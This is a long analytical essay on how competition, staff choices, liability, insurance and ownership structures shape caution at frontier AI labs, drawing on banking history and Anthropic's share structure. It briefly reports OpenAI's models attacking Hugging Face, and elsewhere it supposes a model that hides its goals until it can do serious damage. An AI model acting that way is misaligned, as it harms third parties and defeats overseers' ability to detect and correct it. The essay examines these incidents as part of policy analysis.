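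Some of those who refused may have cared about Anthropic's mission, but staying also turned out to be lucrative. Shares worth $4 million at the company's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion would have been worth nearly $100 million when it went public, before allowing for dilution by new shares. Staff couldn't have been sure of that in 2025, but the company was growing fast enough for them to expect large gains. People at labs with no particular reputation for caution also turned Meta down. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused an offer worth up to $1.5 billion, but joined Meta a few months later.

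### Whether recruits reward responsible labs

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes competition for staff as a force for caution. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of a responsible practice he calls X. He asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

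A safety practice that costs little can plausibly pay for itself by attracting researchers. Suppose a practice costs a lab $50 million a year and attracts ten researchers who would otherwise each have required an extra $10 million a year in pay. The lab saves a net $50 million a year, which gives rivals a reason to copy the practice. Once they all have, it no longer helps anyone recruit, but the industry is more careful. Savings of this size wouldn't give a lab reason to hold back a model for a year if the delay cost it tens of billions of dollars.

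Amodei names no practice or company, and he has a stake in the story. The copying that outsiders can see may have other causes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, but the British government had also asked labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Government has also helped the outside evaluators whom Anthropic agreed to admit. Amodei notes that an agreement between the White House and AI companies recommends similar steps.

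The best independent evidence comes from *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). One of OpenAI's investors told Curi that the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill that would require independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development after some researchers openly criticised the group. Anthropic's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

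Other pressures were at work too. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policies depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing, and other sources pointed to a political backlash against AI. But even the investor thought that losing researchers would be worse than accepting regulation. Researchers' influence came mostly from lab employees arguing with their managers, rather than from recruits choosing between employers.

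Researchers' beliefs about the danger of AI are a poor predictor of where they will work. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Many people at frontier labs are much more worried than that. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

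Success can also weaken a lab's appeal to people who care about caution, because it attracts others who want to get rich. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Anthropic's interviews include a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, but candidates can guess the right answer. The Chinese technology site 新智元, in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), repeated an internet user's unconfirmed story about an applicant who deleted every post supporting open-source AI, practised calling it a security risk, and got a job paying $1 million a year.

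### Resigning over safety

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The State of AI, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. His case supports Amodei's claim about why people join, but it also suggests that a reputation for safety can attract people who will leave if the company disappoints them.

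Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to skip steps in overseeing its models.

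OpenAI had lost many more people in this way. Amodei and other founders of Anthropic left it in 2020 and 2021. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left.

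Such departures can make a lab less careful even if its managers don't change their minds. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous release. If ten of those 20 resign and only one of their ten replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 11. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so fewer remain to complain. If the researchers who leave join a more careful lab, as Leike did, the industry as a whole may be no less careful, but the lab they left has fewer people to restrain it.

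Resignations can also increase outside pressure. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this put his shares at risk. After journalists reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and removed them from its exit documents. Former employees could then criticise the company without risking their shares.

Coxon reached a much larger audience. His post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Forlini (2026) in *Fortune*. Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported some of his claims and kept their jobs. Amodei published his call to slow down within a week, and 郑 (2026) linked the two events in her account of that month's debate, *"AI减速论"砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*.

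Coxon was probably not the main cause. As Nolan reported, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face that month. A resignation probably has the most influence when many colleagues already agree with it and feel safe saying so. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi saw this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, though OpenAI said the employees had broken its trust.

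### Caution, success and money

Researchers don't seem to punish caution in itself. Anthropic kept a larger share of its staff than its main rivals did while presenting itself as the most careful lab, and its early recruits joined before it had a leading model. This is some evidence that caution helps with hiring, at least when a lab is small and most of its applicants care about its mission.

But researchers don't seem to punish a loss of caution much either. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and in the following months it hired Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind. They may still have thought Anthropic more careful than the alternatives, but its best-known commitment was evidently not essential to them. Meta had neither a reputation for caution nor a leading model, but it attracted more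 of the researchers on Keenable's list than any other lab because it offered so much money.

Google DeepMind's loss of staff suggests that a careful lab would lose researchers if it fell behind. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some also disliked stricter rules on publishing and the shift from open-ended research to products. A long delay for safety could cause several of the same problems, though none of the complaints was that DeepMind was too careful.

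On this evidence, talented researchers mainly choose labs that are successful and pay well, and prefer a careful lab when they give up little by joining it. They have done more for caution by arguing with their employers than by choosing where to work. Their influence depends on how hard they are to replace. As AI does more of the labs' research, managers will need fewer researchers and may find it easier to ignore those who object.

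## Making those who take the risk bear the loss

Competition favours speed partly because the rewards come early, while the losses come late and often fall on somebody else. Speed would lose some of its advantage if the people who chose it bore those losses. Suppose a careful lender makes $2 million a year. A careless one makes $3 million, but each year's loans have an even chance of losing $5 million three years later. Careless lending pays better if the investors who bought the loans bear that loss, but it makes only $500,000 a year on average if the lender does.

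However, the careless lender still reports higher profits for the first three years, and impatient funders may have moved their money to it by then. The threat of a loss also deters only people who think the loss could happen, and many bank chief executives apparently did not think so before 2008.

### Bankers who married before and after a law

For much of the nineteenth century, an American husband's creditors could seize property his wife had brought to the marriage. The New England states ended this at different times, and only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same job could therefore have different amounts at stake. If each had $10,000 and had married a woman with another $10,000, the one who married before the law changed could lose $20,000 and the other only $10,000.

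*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after such a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

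This is unusually good evidence that personal liability makes bankers careful, because few couples would have chosen a wedding date with a bank's lending policy in mind. Bankers who married later were also younger on average, but the states changed their laws in different years, so the younger bankers were not always the protected ones. The banks were small, though, and one manager could decide most of the lending, whereas if hundreds of people trained a model, it is harder to say whose decision made it dangerous.

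Personal liability can deter people who could never compensate their victims in full, such as bankers whose household property would have covered only part of a failed bank's losses. The head of a frontier lab could not pay for a catastrophe either, but might hesitate to release a model if the decision could cost them their fortune. However, companies usually buy insurance that covers their executives against lawsuits, which removes much of this threat.

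### Double liability for shareholders

Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks could lose more than they had invested. Under double liability, the shareholders of a failed bank had to pay its creditors up to the par value of their shares, the amount printed on the certificate. Someone who had paid $120 for a share with a par value of $100 could lose $220. From 1913, shareholders in national banks who sold in the 60 days before a failure still had to pay if the buyer couldn't.

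*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared states with and without double liability laws. The laws seemed to reduce risk-taking, but they did not guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble at once. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) found that banks borrowed less where their owners faced extra liability. Other economists have found no reduction in risk before the Great Depression, although depositors were less likely to rush to withdraw their money. Depositors who expected shareholders to help repay them had less reason to watch the bank, which may have offset the shareholders' greater care.

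Thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, and the officials winding them up billed shareholders under the double liability rule, though many had already lost their savings. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller calculated in 1992 that officials had collected only about half of what they demanded from national bank shareholders over the life of the rule. Federal deposit insurance, which began in 1934, protected depositors better, and Congress and the states soon dropped double liability. *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* argues that the rule lasted while it was a good bargain between shareholders and creditors and ended when it no longer was. Mitchener and Richardson thought the New Deal reforms may have contributed to the heavy borrowing before 2008.

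The old double liability rule would do almost nothing at a frontier lab, because it limited what shareholders owed to the par value of their shares, which American technology companies usually set at a fraction of a cent. A modern version could set the limit at the price investors paid. Funders would then have a strong reason to ask about safety before they bought shares. But pension savers would also receive bills after a catastrophe, when they could least afford to pay, and such bills helped make double liability unpopular in the 1930s.

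### Bonuses that bankers can lose

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make bankers wait for their bonuses. From 2011, European Union rules required banks to hold back at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who could take large risks, and 60% of the biggest bonuses, for at least three years. A bank could cancel the unpaid part if losses appeared during that time. In 2015 Britain began requiring banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for up to seven years after awarding them, and it later made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for the last instalment.

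Economic theory supports these rules only under certain conditions. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp showed that a moderate delay in paying bonuses reliably makes managers more careful only if they have good offers elsewhere. Their employer must then increase the bonus to make up for the wait, so they have more to lose. A very long delay makes managers less careful, because rewarding care becomes so expensive that the employer settles for less of it. Researchers at frontier labs have excellent offers elsewhere, so a moderate delay might make them more careful.

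There is little evidence about real bankers, because the effects of the pay rules are hard to separate from those of the higher capital requirements that reached most large European banks at about the same time. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner studied a related EU rule that capped bonuses at the level of salary, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Banks raised fixed pay to compensate, and the economists found no sign that the banks took less risk. The cap also undermined deferral, because a bank can't cancel a salary it has already paid. Britain abolished the cap in 2023.

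In laboratory experiments run by Qun Harris, Misa Tanaka and colleagues for the Bank of England, participants took less risk when they could lose their bonuses later. The effect weakened when they had to reach a high target to earn a bonus. Staff who expect a large reward for finishing a race first face the same kind of target, so the threat of losing bonuses may do less to slow them.

Britain also made individual executives answerable to regulators. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a named executive is responsible for each important part of a bank's business. If the bank breaks a rule in that part, regulators can fine or ban the executive for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The parliamentary commission that investigated HBOS had recommended the regime. Nearly all the firms that regulators surveyed for a 2020 review said the regime had improved behaviour,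 although firms have an incentive to give their supervisor a favourable answer.

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators later used the regime to fine the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that its supplier was prepared. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation. Abarca's fine was small by comparison, but it would have made it harder for him to find work in banking. A similar rule for AI could require each lab to name the executive accountable for a model's release.

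Britain has since moved to relax both restraints. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the administrative burden of the Senior Managers Regime. In October regulators cut the wait for senior bankers' bonuses to four years and let banks start paying out the bonuses after one year. The regulators said this would help make Britain more competitive. A country that makes its bankers wait longer than other countries do may lose them, so competition can weaken the rules as well as the firms they apply to.

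Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares that vest over time, which mainly rewards them for staying rather than for avoiding harm. Once the shares vest, a researcher can usually keep them even if a model they trained turns out to be dangerous. Companies listed on Nasdaq, which now include Anthropic, must recover some executive pay when they correct misstated accounts. This requirement doesn't cover accidents or shares that vest solely with time.

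A lab could copy the banks by holding back part of its researchers' shares until a model had been in use for several years, and cancelling them if serious flaws appeared. This would also give researchers less reason to change employers before a mistake shows. But OpenAI has instead made shares vest faster, and a lab that made researchers wait longer would have to pay them more unless the whole industry did the same.

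### Keeping part of the loans

Another remedy came out of the mortgage boom. If lenders were careless because they could sell their loans, the law could make someone in the chain keep part of the risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires the issuer of a loan-backed security to keep at least 5% of the credit risk and forbids it from hedging that share.

The issuer can keep its 5% in different ways. If it pools $1 billion of loans, it can keep 5% of every class of security, or it can keep the riskiest $50 million, which absorbs losses before other investors lose anything.

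| Loss on the pool | Issuer's loss with a twentieth of every class | Issuer's loss with the riskiest $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1.5 million | $30 million |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | $10 million | $50 million |

An issuer that holds the riskiest slice has a much stronger reason to avoid ordinary losses. But once losses pass $50 million, it has nothing more to lose, so it no longer has a financial reason to limit them.

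Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, tested the risk retention rule on loans for commercial property, where it took effect in December 2016. About 60% of that market was exempt because Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a similar agency guaranteed the securities. Furfine compared changes in exempt and non-exempt loans, using a sample of 62,155. After the rule took effect, non-exempt loans covered about 3.6 percentage points less of a property's value, and had interest rates about 0.47 percentage points higher, than the changes in exempt loans would have predicted. The higher rate adds about $47,000 a year in interest on a $10 million loan.

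Issuers and specialist investors kept roughly three times as much risk as before, and the loans got into trouble less often than similar ones. Lenders hurried to securitise loans in the months before the rule began, so they evidently expected it to cost them something. Nearly all the exempt loans were for apartment buildings, but the main results held when Furfine looked at those alone. The data end in early 2018, in a good economy, so they cannot show how the loans would fare in a crash. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing loans from the same lender at the same time, in deals where the lender had kept part of the risk and deals where it had not.

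The rule is weakest for home loans, which were at the centre of the crisis. The Richmond Fed explained that an issuer need not keep any risk if every loan in the pool is a "qualified" mortgage that meets a safety standard. Furfine cites researchers who questioned why this standard ignored credit scores and deposit size, which both help predict default. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Little Impact Expected from DFA’s Risk-Retention* (2015) reported that analysts at Moody's expected no effect on the overall volume of home-loan securities. According to PolicyRisk, a court later exempted many managers of corporate loan pools from the rule as well, because they buy the loans from others and so do not count as securitisers.

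Keeping risk can also make a crisis worse. Furfine notes Paul Willen's argument that financial firms had too much exposure to property before 2008. Citigroup, for example, lost heavily on mortgage securities it had kept.

A lab can shift its models' risks onto others through contracts, though it does not sell those risks off in slices. It might, for example, require business customers to cover any damages a court awards against it. Banning such contracts would be the closest equivalent to the ban on hedging.

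### Suing the developer

People harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer for negligence in American courts. They have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when even the developer can't fully explain what the model did. Several proposals would make it easier to hold developers liable. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face looks like such a case. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and its sponsors were still asking for comments on their outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

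A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on AI, would go further. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, a legal category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning they would have to pay however careful they had been. They could not escape liability by showing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design. According to the institute's summary, contracts forcing others to cover a developer's losses would also be void.

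At least one proposal would limit liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would protect a developer from paying for critical harms if it had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A lab could then satisfy the law by publishing a plan, whether or not the plan worked.

Strict liability can stop a lab from releasing a model that does more good than harm, because the lab pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits, of which the lab earns $20 billion and its users keep the rest, and that the expected harm is $30 billion. Society gains $70 billion, but a lab that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 billion and would not release the model. The Institute for Law & AI published a defence of strict liability that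 doesn't account for this. The defence is that strict liability wouldn't discourage innovation, because developers would pay only for the harm they cause and could still afford to build systems that do more good than harm.

Liability can also discourage candour. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted. Under a negligence rule, a memo warning of a danger helps prove that the lab knew about it, so managers have a reason not to want one written. Strict liability weakens that incentive, because the victim doesn't have to show what the lab knew.

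Foreign competitors might escape liability. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill that would let people sue both developers and the businesses that deploy their products, would require foreign providers to register an American agent. Victims could then serve a lawsuit on that agent, but they could still struggle to collect damages from a company with few American assets.

### When the harm exceeds the value of the company

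Even perfect courts can't take more from a company than it has. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and that a precaution costing $20 billion would halve that chance. The precaution would lower the expected harm by $50 billion, much more than it costs. But the lab can lose at most $1 trillion, a tenth of the harm. The precaution would therefore lower the lab's own expected loss by only $5 billion, so the lab saves money by skipping it.

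| What the lab has to pay | What the precaution saves the lab |
|---|---|
| Damages up to its own value | $5 billion |
| The same, plus $90 billion for each near miss | $50 billion |
| Premiums for $10 trillion of insurance | $50 billion |

Liability may add less than even the top row suggests. A catastrophe of that size would probably destroy the lab's business, so its owners stand to lose most of the $1 trillion even without a lawsuit.

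Smaller companies have still less to lose. A start-up worth $10 billion that could do the same damage would bear a thousandth of the cost, and could take risks that would deter a larger competitor. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability for long-term harm to workers grew. Liability can therefore hurt careful firms if business moves to companies with too little money to be worth suing. Training a frontier model costs billions, which keeps very small firms out, but a large company could put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

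### Charging for near misses

One reply is to charge labs for accidents that could have been much worse. The Institute for Law & AI argues that labs should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in such cases to cover harm that a lab could never pay for.

In the example, the lab could not pay for $9 trillion of the possible harm. If there are about 100 near misses for every catastrophe, a court would charge the lab a hundredth of that amount, $90 billion, for each near miss. The precaution cuts the expected number of near misses over the period from one to a half, which saves the lab $45 billion in expected charges. Adding the $5 billion it saves in ordinary liability gives $50 billion, the precaution's full benefit to society. The lab would also pay while it still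 had the money, and its funders would see the charge in its accounts long before any catastrophe.

Weil's proposal is hard to apply because nobody knows how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there were 1,000, the right charge would be $9 billion, and if there were ten, it would be $900 billion. The attack on Hugging Face did so little damage that a court would have to base nearly all of the penalty on a guess. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, so the proposal might need new legislation. Large penalties would also give labs a reason to hide near misses, and a model that concealed its goals until it could do serious damage might produce no near misses to penalize.

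### Making labs insure themselves

Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk before anything went wrong. A fair premium for $10 trillion of cover would be $100 billion, or $50 billion if the lab took the precaution. A careful lab's lower premium would appear in its accounts every year, so even funders who looked only at the latest results would have a reason to prefer that lab. An insurer would also want to inspect the lab before setting the premium.

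No insurer could sell such a policy. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital worldwide, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. This makes credible Anthropic's warning, reported by Nolan, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. An insurer that sold more cover than it could pay for would have the same problem as the lab, since it would collect premiums in good years and go bankrupt in the bad one. Insurers would also have to set premiums without any record of past AI catastrophes.

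A smaller compulsory policy is feasible but has less effect. If the lab had to buy $100 billion of cover on top of its own $1 trillion, the precaution would save it another $500 million, far too little to justify the $20 billion cost. The policy might still help if the insurer required cheap precautions that the lab had neglected.

The American nuclear industry combines private insurance with a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that. A similar fund for AI would not come close to covering $10 trillion, but it would make each lab help pay for its competitors' accidents. A lab that now gains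 customers when a rival slows down to be careful would then have a financial reason to want that caution.

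## Ownership that lets a firm wait

Liability and insurance make carelessness more expensive, while ownership can protect caution by stopping impatient funders from punishing it. A firm may belong to its customers or to partners who have tied up their savings in it, or its founders may keep most of the votes. Such owners can often wait longer for returns than shareholders who watch quarterly results, but many of these arrangements limit how much money the firm can raise.

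### Savings institutions that belong to their customers

American thrifts, or savings and loan associations, take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers. Some are mutuals, which belong to their depositors, and others belong to shareholders. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, argued that shareholders want more risk because they own a thrift's profits without owning its deposits. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $95 million and has $100 million to invest:

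| | Value of the assets afterwards | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $102 million | $7 million |
| Risky loans that succeed | $115 million | $20 million |
| Risky loans that fail | $85 million | nothing |

If success and failure are equally likely, the risky loans are worth $100 million on average, $2 million less than the safe ones. Shareholders still prefer the risky loans, which give them an expected $10 million instead of $7 million. If the loans failed, depositors or their insurer would bear the $10 million shortfall. A mutual's depositors also own its profits, but they can't sell their stake and rarely receive much of the gain from a successful gamble.

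Esty found that the profits of shareholder-owned thrifts varied more than those of mutual thrifts between 1982 and 1988. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) followed two thrifts that had been similar until 1983. One converted, adopted a riskier strategy and failed, but still paid its controlling shareholders significant sums.

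Thrifts choose whether to convert, so these comparisons could mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 mutuals have bold managers and a 30% chance of failing, while the others have a 5% chance. If only the bold 20 convert, shareholder-owned thrifts will fail six times as often as mutuals, even if conversion changes nobody's behaviour. Esty reduced this problem by comparing thrifts with their own past. But managers may convert because they already plan to expand, and they have to invest the money from the share sale. Other economists found no significant change in thrifts' finances after conversion.

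Size could also distort the comparison, since shareholder-owned thrifts can grow faster. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* therefore compares only thrifts the size of a community bank. Among these, mutuals failed much less often than shareholder-owned thrifts from 2007 to 2013, even after adjusting for local economic shocks and differences among the thrifts. Size is thus an unlikely explanation for the gap, but cautious managers' preference for working at mutuals could still be one.

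Caution may also have reduced the mutuals' profits. Simons (1992) described a theory that managers of mutuals choose safer but less profitable projects, and that conversion makes a thrift more efficient as well as riskier. Mutuals also can't sell ordinary shares, so they grow mainly by keeping their profits, and a frontier lab could not pay for its compute that way.

### Building societies that became banks

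British building societies are mutuals as well. Six of them became listed banks between 1989 and 2000, and by early 2009 none was still independent:

| | Listed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | The Spanish bank Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in October 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged into HBOS in 2001; Lloyds TSB took over HBOS in January 2009 |
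| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government nationalised it in September 2008 and sold its branches and deposits to Santander |

The table makes conversion look more dangerous than it was. Woolwich and Abbey National lost their independence well before the crisis, and the corporate lending that did HBOS the most damage had been mainly Bank of Scotland's business. Some societies that stayed mutual got into trouble too. Dunfermline failed in March 2009 after lending heavily on commercial property, and Nationwide, the largest society, took over two weakened societies in 2008.

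The law also treated building societies and banks differently. A building society had to raise at least half of its funding from its members. Northern Rock, a bank, was getting only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers by 2007, and it collapsed when the markets that supplied most of the rest closed. The societies' funding rule would have limited its reliance on those markets, however impatient its owners were.

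Customers could also be impatient owners. They had to approve each conversion, and many voted for it because they would receive free shares, often worth more than £1,000. Nationwide's members narrowly rejected a proposal to convert in 1998. An ownership structure gives little protection if its owners can vote to end it in return for a large enough payout.

### Partners and locked-up investors

Wall Street's investment banks were once partnerships. Partners kept most of their wealth in the firm until they retired and could lose their homes if it failed, so they had strong reasons to watch one another's risks. In 1970 the New York Stock Exchange began letting member firms sell shares to the public. Merrill Lynch did so in 1971, Bear Stearns in 1985, Morgan Stanley in 1986 and Goldman Sachs in 1999. In 2008 Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch sold themselves to larger banks, Lehman Brothers went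 bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

The firms also became much larger, so the share sales alone may not be to blame. Goldman's assets grew from about $250 billion in 1999 to $1.1 trillion in 2007, far more than its partners could have supported with their own savings. Alan Morrison and William Wilhelm argued in 2008 that new technology had made large-scale trading more profitable, and that firms went public because they needed capital to compete. If so, competition caused the change in ownership. Bear Stearns collapsed even though its employees still held about a third of its shares.

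Partners could also be impatient. When Goldman lost heavily on trading in 1994, dozens of partners retired, which entitled them to start withdrawing their capital. The firm then changed its rules to make partners leave their money in longer.

Hedge funds can lock up their clients' money by contract. Michael Burry's fund, Scion Capital, bet in 2005 that securities backed by subprime mortgages would collapse. The bet lost money at first, and in 2006 clients asked for their money back. Burry used a clause in their contract to keep about half of it, and some of them threatened to sue. In 2007 the bet earned the clients hundreds of millions of dollars. Without the clause, he would have had to sell much of the position before it paid off.

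George Aragon found in 2007 that hedge funds with lock-ups earned 4 to 7 percentage points a year more than funds without them. He attributed this to their freedom to hold assets that are hard to sell. A lock-up gives the same freedom to a manager who is taking a foolish risk. Managers with a good reputation can demand a lock-up more easily, which might explain some of the difference in returns.

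### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has tried to raise money on the scale of a listed company without giving investors the power they would usually get in return. It remains a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its purpose of developing AI responsibly ahead of profit, though the law rarely requires them to. Only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue over how the directors balance the two.

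The voting rights do more to protect management. Anthropic set them out in its prospectus, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described how they work:

| | What they vote on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | The share lapses when too few founders remain |
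| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No vote on most other matters |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | 49.9% of the vote on most matters | Cannot outvote the founders' share |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | A few specified matters | No general vote |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Their shares gain votes only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

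Issuing more shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' voting majority. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. If all of them keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes. They would then lose little money if the share price fell, whether because of a delay or a reckless release.

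If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. Outside investors would therefore decide any shareholder proposal on which the founders had no majority.

The founders' share disappears after fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in the company that holds it for 90 straight days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover. The trust will keep electing a majority of directors because its share has no end date.

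### Who can overrule the trust

The outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a group of experts who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. Its trustees can't hold shares in the company. They now include Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

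The trustees can influence a release only indirectly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) described the trust as able to block important decisions. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with directors who would.

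The trust has the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board, but it has not always had that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the more basic objection that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had explained in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting, so it had allowed very large majorities of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained power.

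The reply is reasonable, since a badly designed trust that nobody could alter might do lasting harm. But who can alter it matters more now that the founders have their own share. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors can't overrule it alone, which protects it from the people most likely to want faster growth. It has less protection from the managers and staff whose judgement it is supposed to check. Anthropic responds that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL reported.

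### Other labs' owners

OpenAI began as a charity and later created a company to raise money. After a restructuring in October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company and could appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Under OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors must disregard shareholders' profits when they decide safety and security questions.

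On paper, this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, because a committee can halt a release without replacing anyone. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Directors who have just approved a business plan for the company may find it awkward to overrule it on behalf of the foundation.

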